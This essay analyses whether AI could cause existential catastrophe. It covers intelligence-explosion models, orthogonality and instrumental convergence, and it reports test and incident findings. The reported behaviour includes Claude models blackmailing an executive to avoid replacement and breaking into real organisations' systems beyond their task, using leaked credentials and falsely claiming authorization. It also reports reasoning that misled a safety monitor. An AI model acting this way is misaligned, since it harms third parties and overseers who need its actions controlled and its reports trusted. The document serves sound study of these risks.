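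Some causes can raise the growth rate for a while and then stop. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that part of the recent acceleration may come from letting systems compute for longer on each task, which could be a temporary effect. More reinforcement learning could also give a temporary boost. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without increasing the total, but can then double it only once more. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of a curve, because people can check whether it is wrong. If reinforcement learning already takes up most of the training computation and time horizons are still doubling every four months a year later, something else must be causing the growth.

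## Whether AI systems that do AI research would speed progress up

AI systems already do some of the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation is better at this research than the last, progress could keep speeding up even if companies stopped buying chips. This is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted in 1965. It depends on whether AI adds research labor faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

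*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that AI systems that do AI research might speed progress up. Its 22 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

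AI systems could supply far more labor than the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. On tasks that would take a researcher up to a working day, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

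### How r determines whether progress speeds up

Let A stand for software quality, for example the amount of useful work that AI can do on a given set of chips, and C for all the research effort so far. The quantity r is the number of times A doubles when C doubles:

A ∝ C^r

To double A, researchers have to multiply C, the total research ever done, by 2^(1/r). That total has to grow by 41% if r is 2, and to quadruple if r is 0.5.

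Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the research workforce grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice as large. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, the factor is 1 and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. Here are three cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

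| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time compared with the previous doubling | 0.89 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Second doubling | 5.3 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 87 months |
| All ten doublings | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Even when r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the workforce grows by more than that.

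If r stayed at 1.2 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 55 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve without limit on a given set of chips. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and in the first column of the table the doubling time falls to three months at the seventh doubling. Even if training runs never got shorter, each new model could still improve on the last by a bigger factor. Ord describes such growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

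### Where the estimates of r come from

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether software advances alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Both later worked with Chan, and the values of r in the 2026 paper come from a separate analysis by Ho and Whitfill (2025).

Ho and Whitfill compared historical progress in three subfields of AI research with the research labor behind it, which they measured by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies entirely above 1, the value below which progress would slow down.

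Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a forecast with a slightly more general model:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the effective number of researchers, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is how much a larger workforce helps. In this model r is λ/β, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The doubling time is now about four and a half months, so progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

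The value of λ is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves say that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace (λ = 1), a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months with the same r. If it raised the pace by 41% (λ = 0.5), the speed-up would take almost four years. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that loss and repetition will increase as companies add agents and computing power. Anyone who forecasts a sudden explosion therefore has to defend a value for λ as well as for r.

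Chan and colleagues point to errors in both directions in the estimates of r. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements only work well at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains only when companies use a lot of computing power for training. Some of the progress attributed to software may therefore have come from chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

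Another problem is that software can improve in two ways. It can do the same work with less computing power, or do work that no earlier system could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these separately and finds that an explosion needs high enough returns on both. If only efficiency improves, a company just gets more copies of the same researcher. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

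Experiments also need chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, chips may not hold them back. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this, and it could matter more than the exact value of r, because adding AI researchers doesn't speed up progress if they have to wait for chips.

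### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He disputes the claim that AI's general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. That growth would be more extreme than the speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe. Thorstad says the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt it.

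The first is that ideas get harder to find. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. Harris, who wrote another summary, says that chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold.

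The chip figures imply a high r. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. If productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have grown eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, which makes r about 5. The true figure for labor alone is lower, because this measure of effort also includes spending on equipment, but the example shows that research can get much harder while r stays well above 1. One of the forum replies to Thorstad makes the same general point, that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. A defender of the paper answers that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive and only wanted a strong argument that something would overcome them. Estimates of r are an attempt at that argument, but their wide intervals leave it far from conclusive.

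There was no explosion in chip design, even though r was so high for chips. Ramez Naam, in an older passage quoted in *When Machines Improve Machines*, describes how Intel uses its faster chips to design the next generation, with steady growth as the result. The formula for r assumes that AI does all the research, but Intel's computers took over only part of the work, and the rest still needed hundreds of engineers.

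Thorstad's second objection is that a single slow step can hold up the whole process. Suppose AI does 90% of research work instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old pace. Research is then ten times as fast, and making the AI better at its share can't speed it up further. One commenter replies that the inputs to AI research can substitute for each other, so a company short of data can use more computing power to generate some. That helps with data but not with a task that only people can do. For an explosion to continue, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks. Even so, a company stuck at a tenfold speed-up would do ten years of research in one.

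Thorstad's third objection is that physical and resource constraints will impede progress. Transistors are now about ten atoms across, chip factories have become extremely expensive, and dense circuits overheat. These constraints would slow an explosion that depended on better hardware. They would affect a software explosion less directly, because it would use chips that companies already own. They still limit what software can achieve, but Thorstad doesn't show that software is close to that limit.

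Harris's last objection is that large gains in hardware have brought small gains in ability. By his count, the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

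How much this matters depends on the unit of measurement, as it did with METR's time horizons, where linear growth in ability meant exponential growth in the length of tasks. A commenter on the first summary argues that the case for an explosion needs the price of a year's worth of research to fall fast enough, but doesn't need a measure of intelligence. The commenter thinks this could lead to rapid increases in intelligence, but concedes that it isn't enough to establish that AI will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. It more directly supports "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour". Superintelligence requires better abilities, which more labor produces only if the research succeeds.

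Thorstad also criticizes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who pointed out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to create the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from early computing can't show that small gains in ability will always bring large gains in design. Estimates of r have the same weakness. They describe past research by people, and Chan and colleagues admit that economists have tested such models mostly on growth of a few percent a year.

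### How strong the loop is now

Naam, who compared METR's forecasts with company data, has also estimated the strength of the feedback loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a September guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog. He concludes that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

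Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

Chan and colleagues agree that the loop isn't strong enough yet, but they think the newest systems are probably close to the threshold. The two sides disagree about how far away that threshold is, and better measurements could settle the question.

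More recent evidence counts against Naam's last reason. From August to October, a team from METR examined research at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

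The doubling is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. The finding is still evidence against the claim that nothing is accelerating, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because AI can double the speed of research once without causing further doublings.

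Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Smith also cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve rapidly at AI research, as it did at mathematics, where it could practice on problems with answers that a computer can check. Much of AI research does have such answers, such as whether a new training method saves computing power. But in METR's November tests, AI was much weaker at judgment, which is needed to choose which experiments should get a month of a company's chips.

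### What OpenAI's completion rates measure

OpenAI publishes figures on how much research its agents do alone. The latest appeared on November 18 in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
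|---|---:|---:|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates apply only to work that researchers chose to give to agents, and they vary widely by type of task. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rates would rise without any improvement in AI if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, and would understate the improvement if researchers started handing over harder work.

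Anthropic reports a similar trend. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

These figures show how much of the work AI can do, whereas r measures how much better AI gets as a result of the work. Two companies whose agents complete every research task unaided would both report a rate of 100%, but if r is 1.2 at one and 0.7 at the other, progress would speed up at the first and slow down at the second. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such metrics because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

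The completion rates are more useful for judging when AI might do nearly all the research, which is when the formula for r starts to apply. To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software improves for a given amount of research, separately from the effect of extra chips. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.

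### Whether superintelligence needs an explosion

Smith doubts that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an explosion. He had already written in his introduction to Naam's post that "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without an explosion. That forecast extrapolates from the current pace of progress and needs support, but it doesn't depend on r being greater than 1.

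The trajectory claim is only that progress will reach superintelligence soon enough to matter. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates views about the direction of AI from views about its speed and scale, and an explosion concerns speed. If, for illustration, superintelligence were ten doublings of software quality away, the table above would put its arrival at 3.1 years if r is 1.2 and at five years if progress stays steady. In this example, a critic who rules out an explosion moves the predicted arrival back by about two years.

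The slow case, at 27 years, would help the critic much more, but it assumes that companies never add another chip. Growing computing power has supported AI progress so far and could keep doing so even if r is below 1. To deny the trajectory claim, a critic has to argue that chips, human researchers and AI researchers together won't be enough.

An explosion would matter more for how much warning people get. In the steady case, the last five of the ten doublings take two and a half years, but when r is 1.2 they take just over 13 months. Developers would have less than half as long to learn from the last systems before superintelligence.

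## How to judge whether a superintelligent system might want to harm humanity

Extra warning time helps developers only if they can find out what their systems are steering towards. Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards that outcome, and people can test for this by putting obstacles in the AI's way.

Anthropic did this by accident in 2026. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Registering required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money, so the model looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, so in this sense it wanted to upload the package.

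To support the motive claim, proponents must also show that the system's goals would threaten human survival or human control. To show this, they rely on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.

### Whether a very intelligent machine would have good goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom was answering many people's first thought, that a truly intelligent machine would be too wise to kill everyone. "More or less" allows for odd cases, such as a machine whose final goal is to be stupid.

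Decision theory gives the cleanest argument for the thesis. An ideal agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

The sum runs over possible outcomes o. P is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes the action, and U is how much it values that outcome. P contains all of the agent's knowledge and skill at prediction. An engineer could reverse the sign of U without changing P, and the agent would be just as good at bringing about the opposite results. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score for general intelligence, also pursues whatever reward its designers choose.

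This shows that the combination is possible for an ideal agent. But companies don't write P and U separately when they build AI. Training adjusts one large set of numbers that produces both the abilities and the goals, so some combinations may be far more likely than others. Orthogonality removes one reason to be sure that a superintelligence would be harmless, but gives no reason to expect harm.

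In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the usual argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. But they argue that the prediction that machines will outgrow human control relies on general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. A machine with general intelligence could wonder why it was making paperclips. If the two premises use different senses of "intelligence", the argument's conclusion doesn't follow from them.

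The objection is much weaker because the argument defines superintelligence only by what a system can do. A superintelligence would reason about ethics very well whenever this helped it predict people, and it could work out exactly what a moral philosopher would say about the paperclips without changing its plans. Con artists, similarly, often understand their victims' feelings very well and cheat them anyway. To defend the objection, a critic has to show that no machine could become that capable without also being moved by moral reasons. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it, but a stronger motivation can override it. A machine that reconsidered its goals would also need a standard to judge them by, and it would start with the standards its training had produced.

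### Why different goals might call for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless something counteracted them.

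Bostrom generalized the idea in a 2012 paper. He argued that some means raise an agent's chances of success for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list included staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources.

A simple model shows why this might be true. Imagine a machine at a fork, where the left path ends in shutdown and the right path leads to k other outcomes, any of which the machine can choose. If nobody knows anything about its goal, each of the k + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most. The chance that it does better by going right is therefore

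k / (k + 1).

This is 75% with three outcomes on the right, and 99% with 99. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a machine learning paper, proves a much more general result for agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. The proof takes any set of rewards and shuffles them among the states. In environments with suitable symmetries, most of the shuffled versions make it optimal to keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

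The result applies to agents that choose perfectly and whose goals are, in effect, random. Developers train machines to have particular goals, and if training reliably produces machines that accept shutdown, the 99% figure doesn't apply to them. An agent can also keep its options open without harming anyone.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the idea in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that a rational agent, even one with random desires, is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve those desires, or allow more choices later. He found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

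In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, sees some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. People often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless they know what it is trying to do. For example, a billion dollars would help with some goals, and a million loyal followers with others. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. A superintelligence might be such an agent. The motive claim therefore depends partly on the success claim, because better odds of seizing control would give agents with a wider range of goals a reason to try.

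### How much power an AI would want

An agent with good reason to seek power may not want all of it. Svarc makes this point in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, against Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, whose two-premise argument ends with AI destroying humanity. A parent needs some money and influence to look after children, but more power isn't always in the parent's interest. Svarc argues that to get from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, Cappelen and his co-authors must defend the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best way to get what it wants overall, even when doing so destroys humanity. An advanced AI would probably have many goals, and these might include deferring to people or avoiding violence.

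Svarc adds that conflict needn't end in destruction. Nation-states favor their own citizens and clash constantly, but this alone doesn't show they will wipe out humanity. Anyone who predicts they will has to describe how, for instance by pointing to nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they sympathize with both points but that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between rivals of comparable strength. People may have no way to deter a machine vastly more powerful than they are. They also said they had claimed only that giving AI the right goals was less likely to work than optimists think, not that it was extremely unlikely to work. For power-seeking, they suggest estimating three probabilities: that the AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly (by constantly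 destroying and replacing it, for example), and that a catastrophe follows if both are true.

If these probabilities are 50%, 40% and 20%, the combined risk from this route is 4%. Cappelen and colleagues need only a few percentage points from it, because they treat it as one difficulty among several. But a critic who estimates 10%, 10% and 1% gets a risk of 0.01%. Svarc is right that nobody has shown that powerful AI *will* enter destructive conflict with people. It still *might*, but theory alone doesn't show whether the chance is large enough to worry about. To find out, people have to look at how companies make AI systems and what those systems do.

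### How training can produce an unintended goal

Training rewards what a system does, and different goals can lead to the same behavior. Svarc discusses a simple example from research by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who gave a language model examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the value of any unknown variable. Every example had two unknowns, so the examples fit two rules equally well, one of asking only when a variable is unknown and one of always asking before answering.

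| Unknown variables | "Ask for what is missing" | "Ask at least once" |
|---|---|---|
| Two (all the examples) | Asks, then answers | Asks, then answers |
| One or three | Asks, then answers | Asks, then answers |
| None | Answers immediately | Asks a needless question |

The researchers intended the first rule, but when they gave the model an expression with no unknowns, it generated a needless question. Testing only on expressions with unknowns could not have revealed the difference.

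As Svarc says, there is a big difference between asking a needless question and ending humanity. Shah and colleagues also designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. But the same ambiguity could matter much more in other cases. For example, the goals "help people" and "do whatever the person checking your work will approve of" lead to the same behavior as long as someone competent is checking.

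### Katja Grace's objection

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that companies and training processes may favor goal-directed systems, but doubts that these will be utility maximizers, which always choose whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. Most goals would be deadly in a maximizer because it could use almost everything in the universe to raise its score. But no physical system can do the required calculation exactly, so real systems fall somewhere on a spectrum of goal-directedness that starts with thermostats.

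Grace describes a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple reflexes, each of which produces a particular movement in a particular situation. The robot tidies reliably, but it never searches for strange new ways to do so and is under no pressure to become more single-minded.

Buyers want AI systems that can pursue an objective without constant direction, which favors more goal-directed systems. But if systems that come close to maximizing an objective keep causing damage, buyers also have a reason to choose much less goal-directed ones. Employers, similarly, often prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that companies will probably favor more goal-directed systems than is good for society, since other people bear some of the harm.

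Some proponents argue that systems will become more like maximizers on their own, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful and a clever system will fix them. In Grace's counterexample, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently and decides to value them equally. This doesn't help, because its preferences are still circular.

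Grace also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. A person drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. An AI that learned human values from many examples might come similarly close. As she acknowledges, the comparison fails if a system understands what its trainers want and only pretends to want it too, because its real values could then be almost anything.

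In 2022, Grace raised the possibility of an economy with few agents, in which people mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output. Companies have since made agents their main products, but whether those agents resemble maximizers depends on how they behave under pressure.

### Blackmail in an invented company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model managed email for an invented company and had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80%. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's instructions, the blackmail nearly disappeared.

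The scenario was contrived. It left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, and the emails made the blackmail material hard to miss. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real (55%) than when the reasoning treated it as a test (6.5%).

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried several remedies. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 made harmful choices in three such scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

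| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the AI's values | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because all of those examples showed an AI resisting temptation in a situation much like the test. The last row is more surprising. In those examples a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet they changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate of harmful choices rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement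 of how Claude should behave).

They think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in training. Anthropic had taught the Claude 4 models to behave well in conversation but had hardly covered situations where they use tools and act alone. The models then relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories in which AI systems turn against people. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

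If this explanation is right, Claude blackmailed the executive because AIs in stories often do such things, and it may not have reasoned that survival would serve its goal. The 2025 tests would then be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. Even so, a company trained a model to be helpful and got one that would blackmail people in some situations.

A shorter account of the work, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. But a perfect score doesn't mean much if developers train on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

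### Break-ins at real companies

Less than three months after *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations' systems. In September, it analyzed four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Anthropic, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each.

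Fifteen outside systems installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package before PyPI took it down. They apparently all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling the internet a simulation. When Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

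To test whether the model's stated belief affected its actions, researchers replayed the transcript from the moment when it was about to commit to its plan. When they added signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Adding a line that said outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by that route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

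Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's website, but attacked it anyway because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When asked during replays whether it had authorization, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that its actions weren't permitted. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The model evidently knew enough to see the problem, but didn't act on that knowledge until someone asked. Müller and Cannon's critics could cite this as a small example of how a system can understand a rule without following it.

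These agents don't look much like maximizers. When researchers reminded Claude Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its turn, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A consistent maximizer would give the instruction the same weight three turns later. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making the target unreachable. Another configuration error prevented it from quitting, so it went on to break into an outside machine, and it tried to give up seven more times along the way.

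Grace therefore seems right about the kind of goal-directedness companies have produced so far. But the incidents also show that a system can cause harm without being a maximizer. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded real users' data and deleted an account to finish an exercise that nobody needed it to finish. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. It also scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behavior, such as getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, with minimal real-world effects. This is evidence that models can pursue small goals recklessly, but hardly any evidence that they want control.

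Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would cause harm in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. In 2025, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it thought the scenario was real. The change may be good news, but a model that wrongly concluded the real world was a simulation could do a lot of damage.

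### What carries over to far more capable systems

Anthropic says its pre-release testing gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Jack Lindsey, who studies the internal processes of Anthropic's models, describes a more general problem in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

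This is compatible with the success of the advice examples in *Teaching Claude Why*, since training can generalize well in some cases and badly in most. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. But people already knew how to measure these failures, while nobody had a benchmark for Claude Mythos 5's behavior until after the incident.

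The percentages from current models can't be applied to a superintelligence, because they vary too much with the scenario and the training. They also don't simply rise with ability. Claude Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 but behaved much better. But as long as companies keep using similar methods, a superintelligence's training will also select for behavior in the situations it covers, and different goals could produce that same behavior. The needless question and the PyPI upload both came from situations that the developers hadn't covered.

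Good behavior may carry over even less well than bad. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs." Developers can't safely test a superintelligence in such a situation, because a failed test could itself be the catastrophe. Today's models have never had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so their not having tried is little evidence of what a system with that chance would do. Tarsney's exception supports this conclusion, because near-absolute power would be useful for many goals that currently give a model no reason to seek power.

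Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but said he remained very worried about alignment in the future. The two views are consistent if future systems will face situations that current ones don't.

Models may also become harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. During the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation was convincing. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions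 and their results, it flagged about 50%.

### Evidence that would raise or lower the estimate

New evidence helps us judge a system's goals only if a system with good goals and one with harmful goals would probably produce different results. Friendly answers from a chatbot don't help, since a system that merely wanted approval would give them too. A single dramatic transcript from a scenario designed to produce blackmail doesn't help much either.

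The motive claim would become less likely if methods that worked on small models also worked, unchanged, on models hundreds of times larger and in situations their designers hadn't thought of. Better tools for reading a model's internal processes could also make the claim less likely. Researchers could test such tools by secretly training unwanted goals into some models and asking colleagues to find them. If the colleagues succeeded nearly every time and then found no similar goals in the models that companies sell, that would be much stronger evidence against the claim than good behavior alone. Another piece of evidence against it would be models turning down chances to gain power when they believed the chances were real and nobody was watching.

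The claim would become more likely if harmful behavior increased with ability even as training improved, or if a model kept going after being clearly told to stop and hid what it was doing. It would be most worrying if a model pursued the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number. If it had gone on to collect money after it no longer needed the number, that would have been far stronger evidence of the power-seeking that Omohundro predicted.

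## How to judge whether it would succeed

If a superintelligence with harmful goals tried to gain power, people would presumably try to stop it. The success claim is that the superintelligence would probably win. How believable that is depends on what counts as winning, because some outcomes are much harder to bring about than others.

### What counts as success

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three ways humanity could permanently lose its future. Everyone could die, civilization could collapse so badly that the survivors could never rebuild it, or people could stay alive, and even prosper, but permanently lose any real influence over what happens to them. A disaster that humanity recovers from doesn't count, even if it kills a great many people.

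| Outcome | What would have to happen | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
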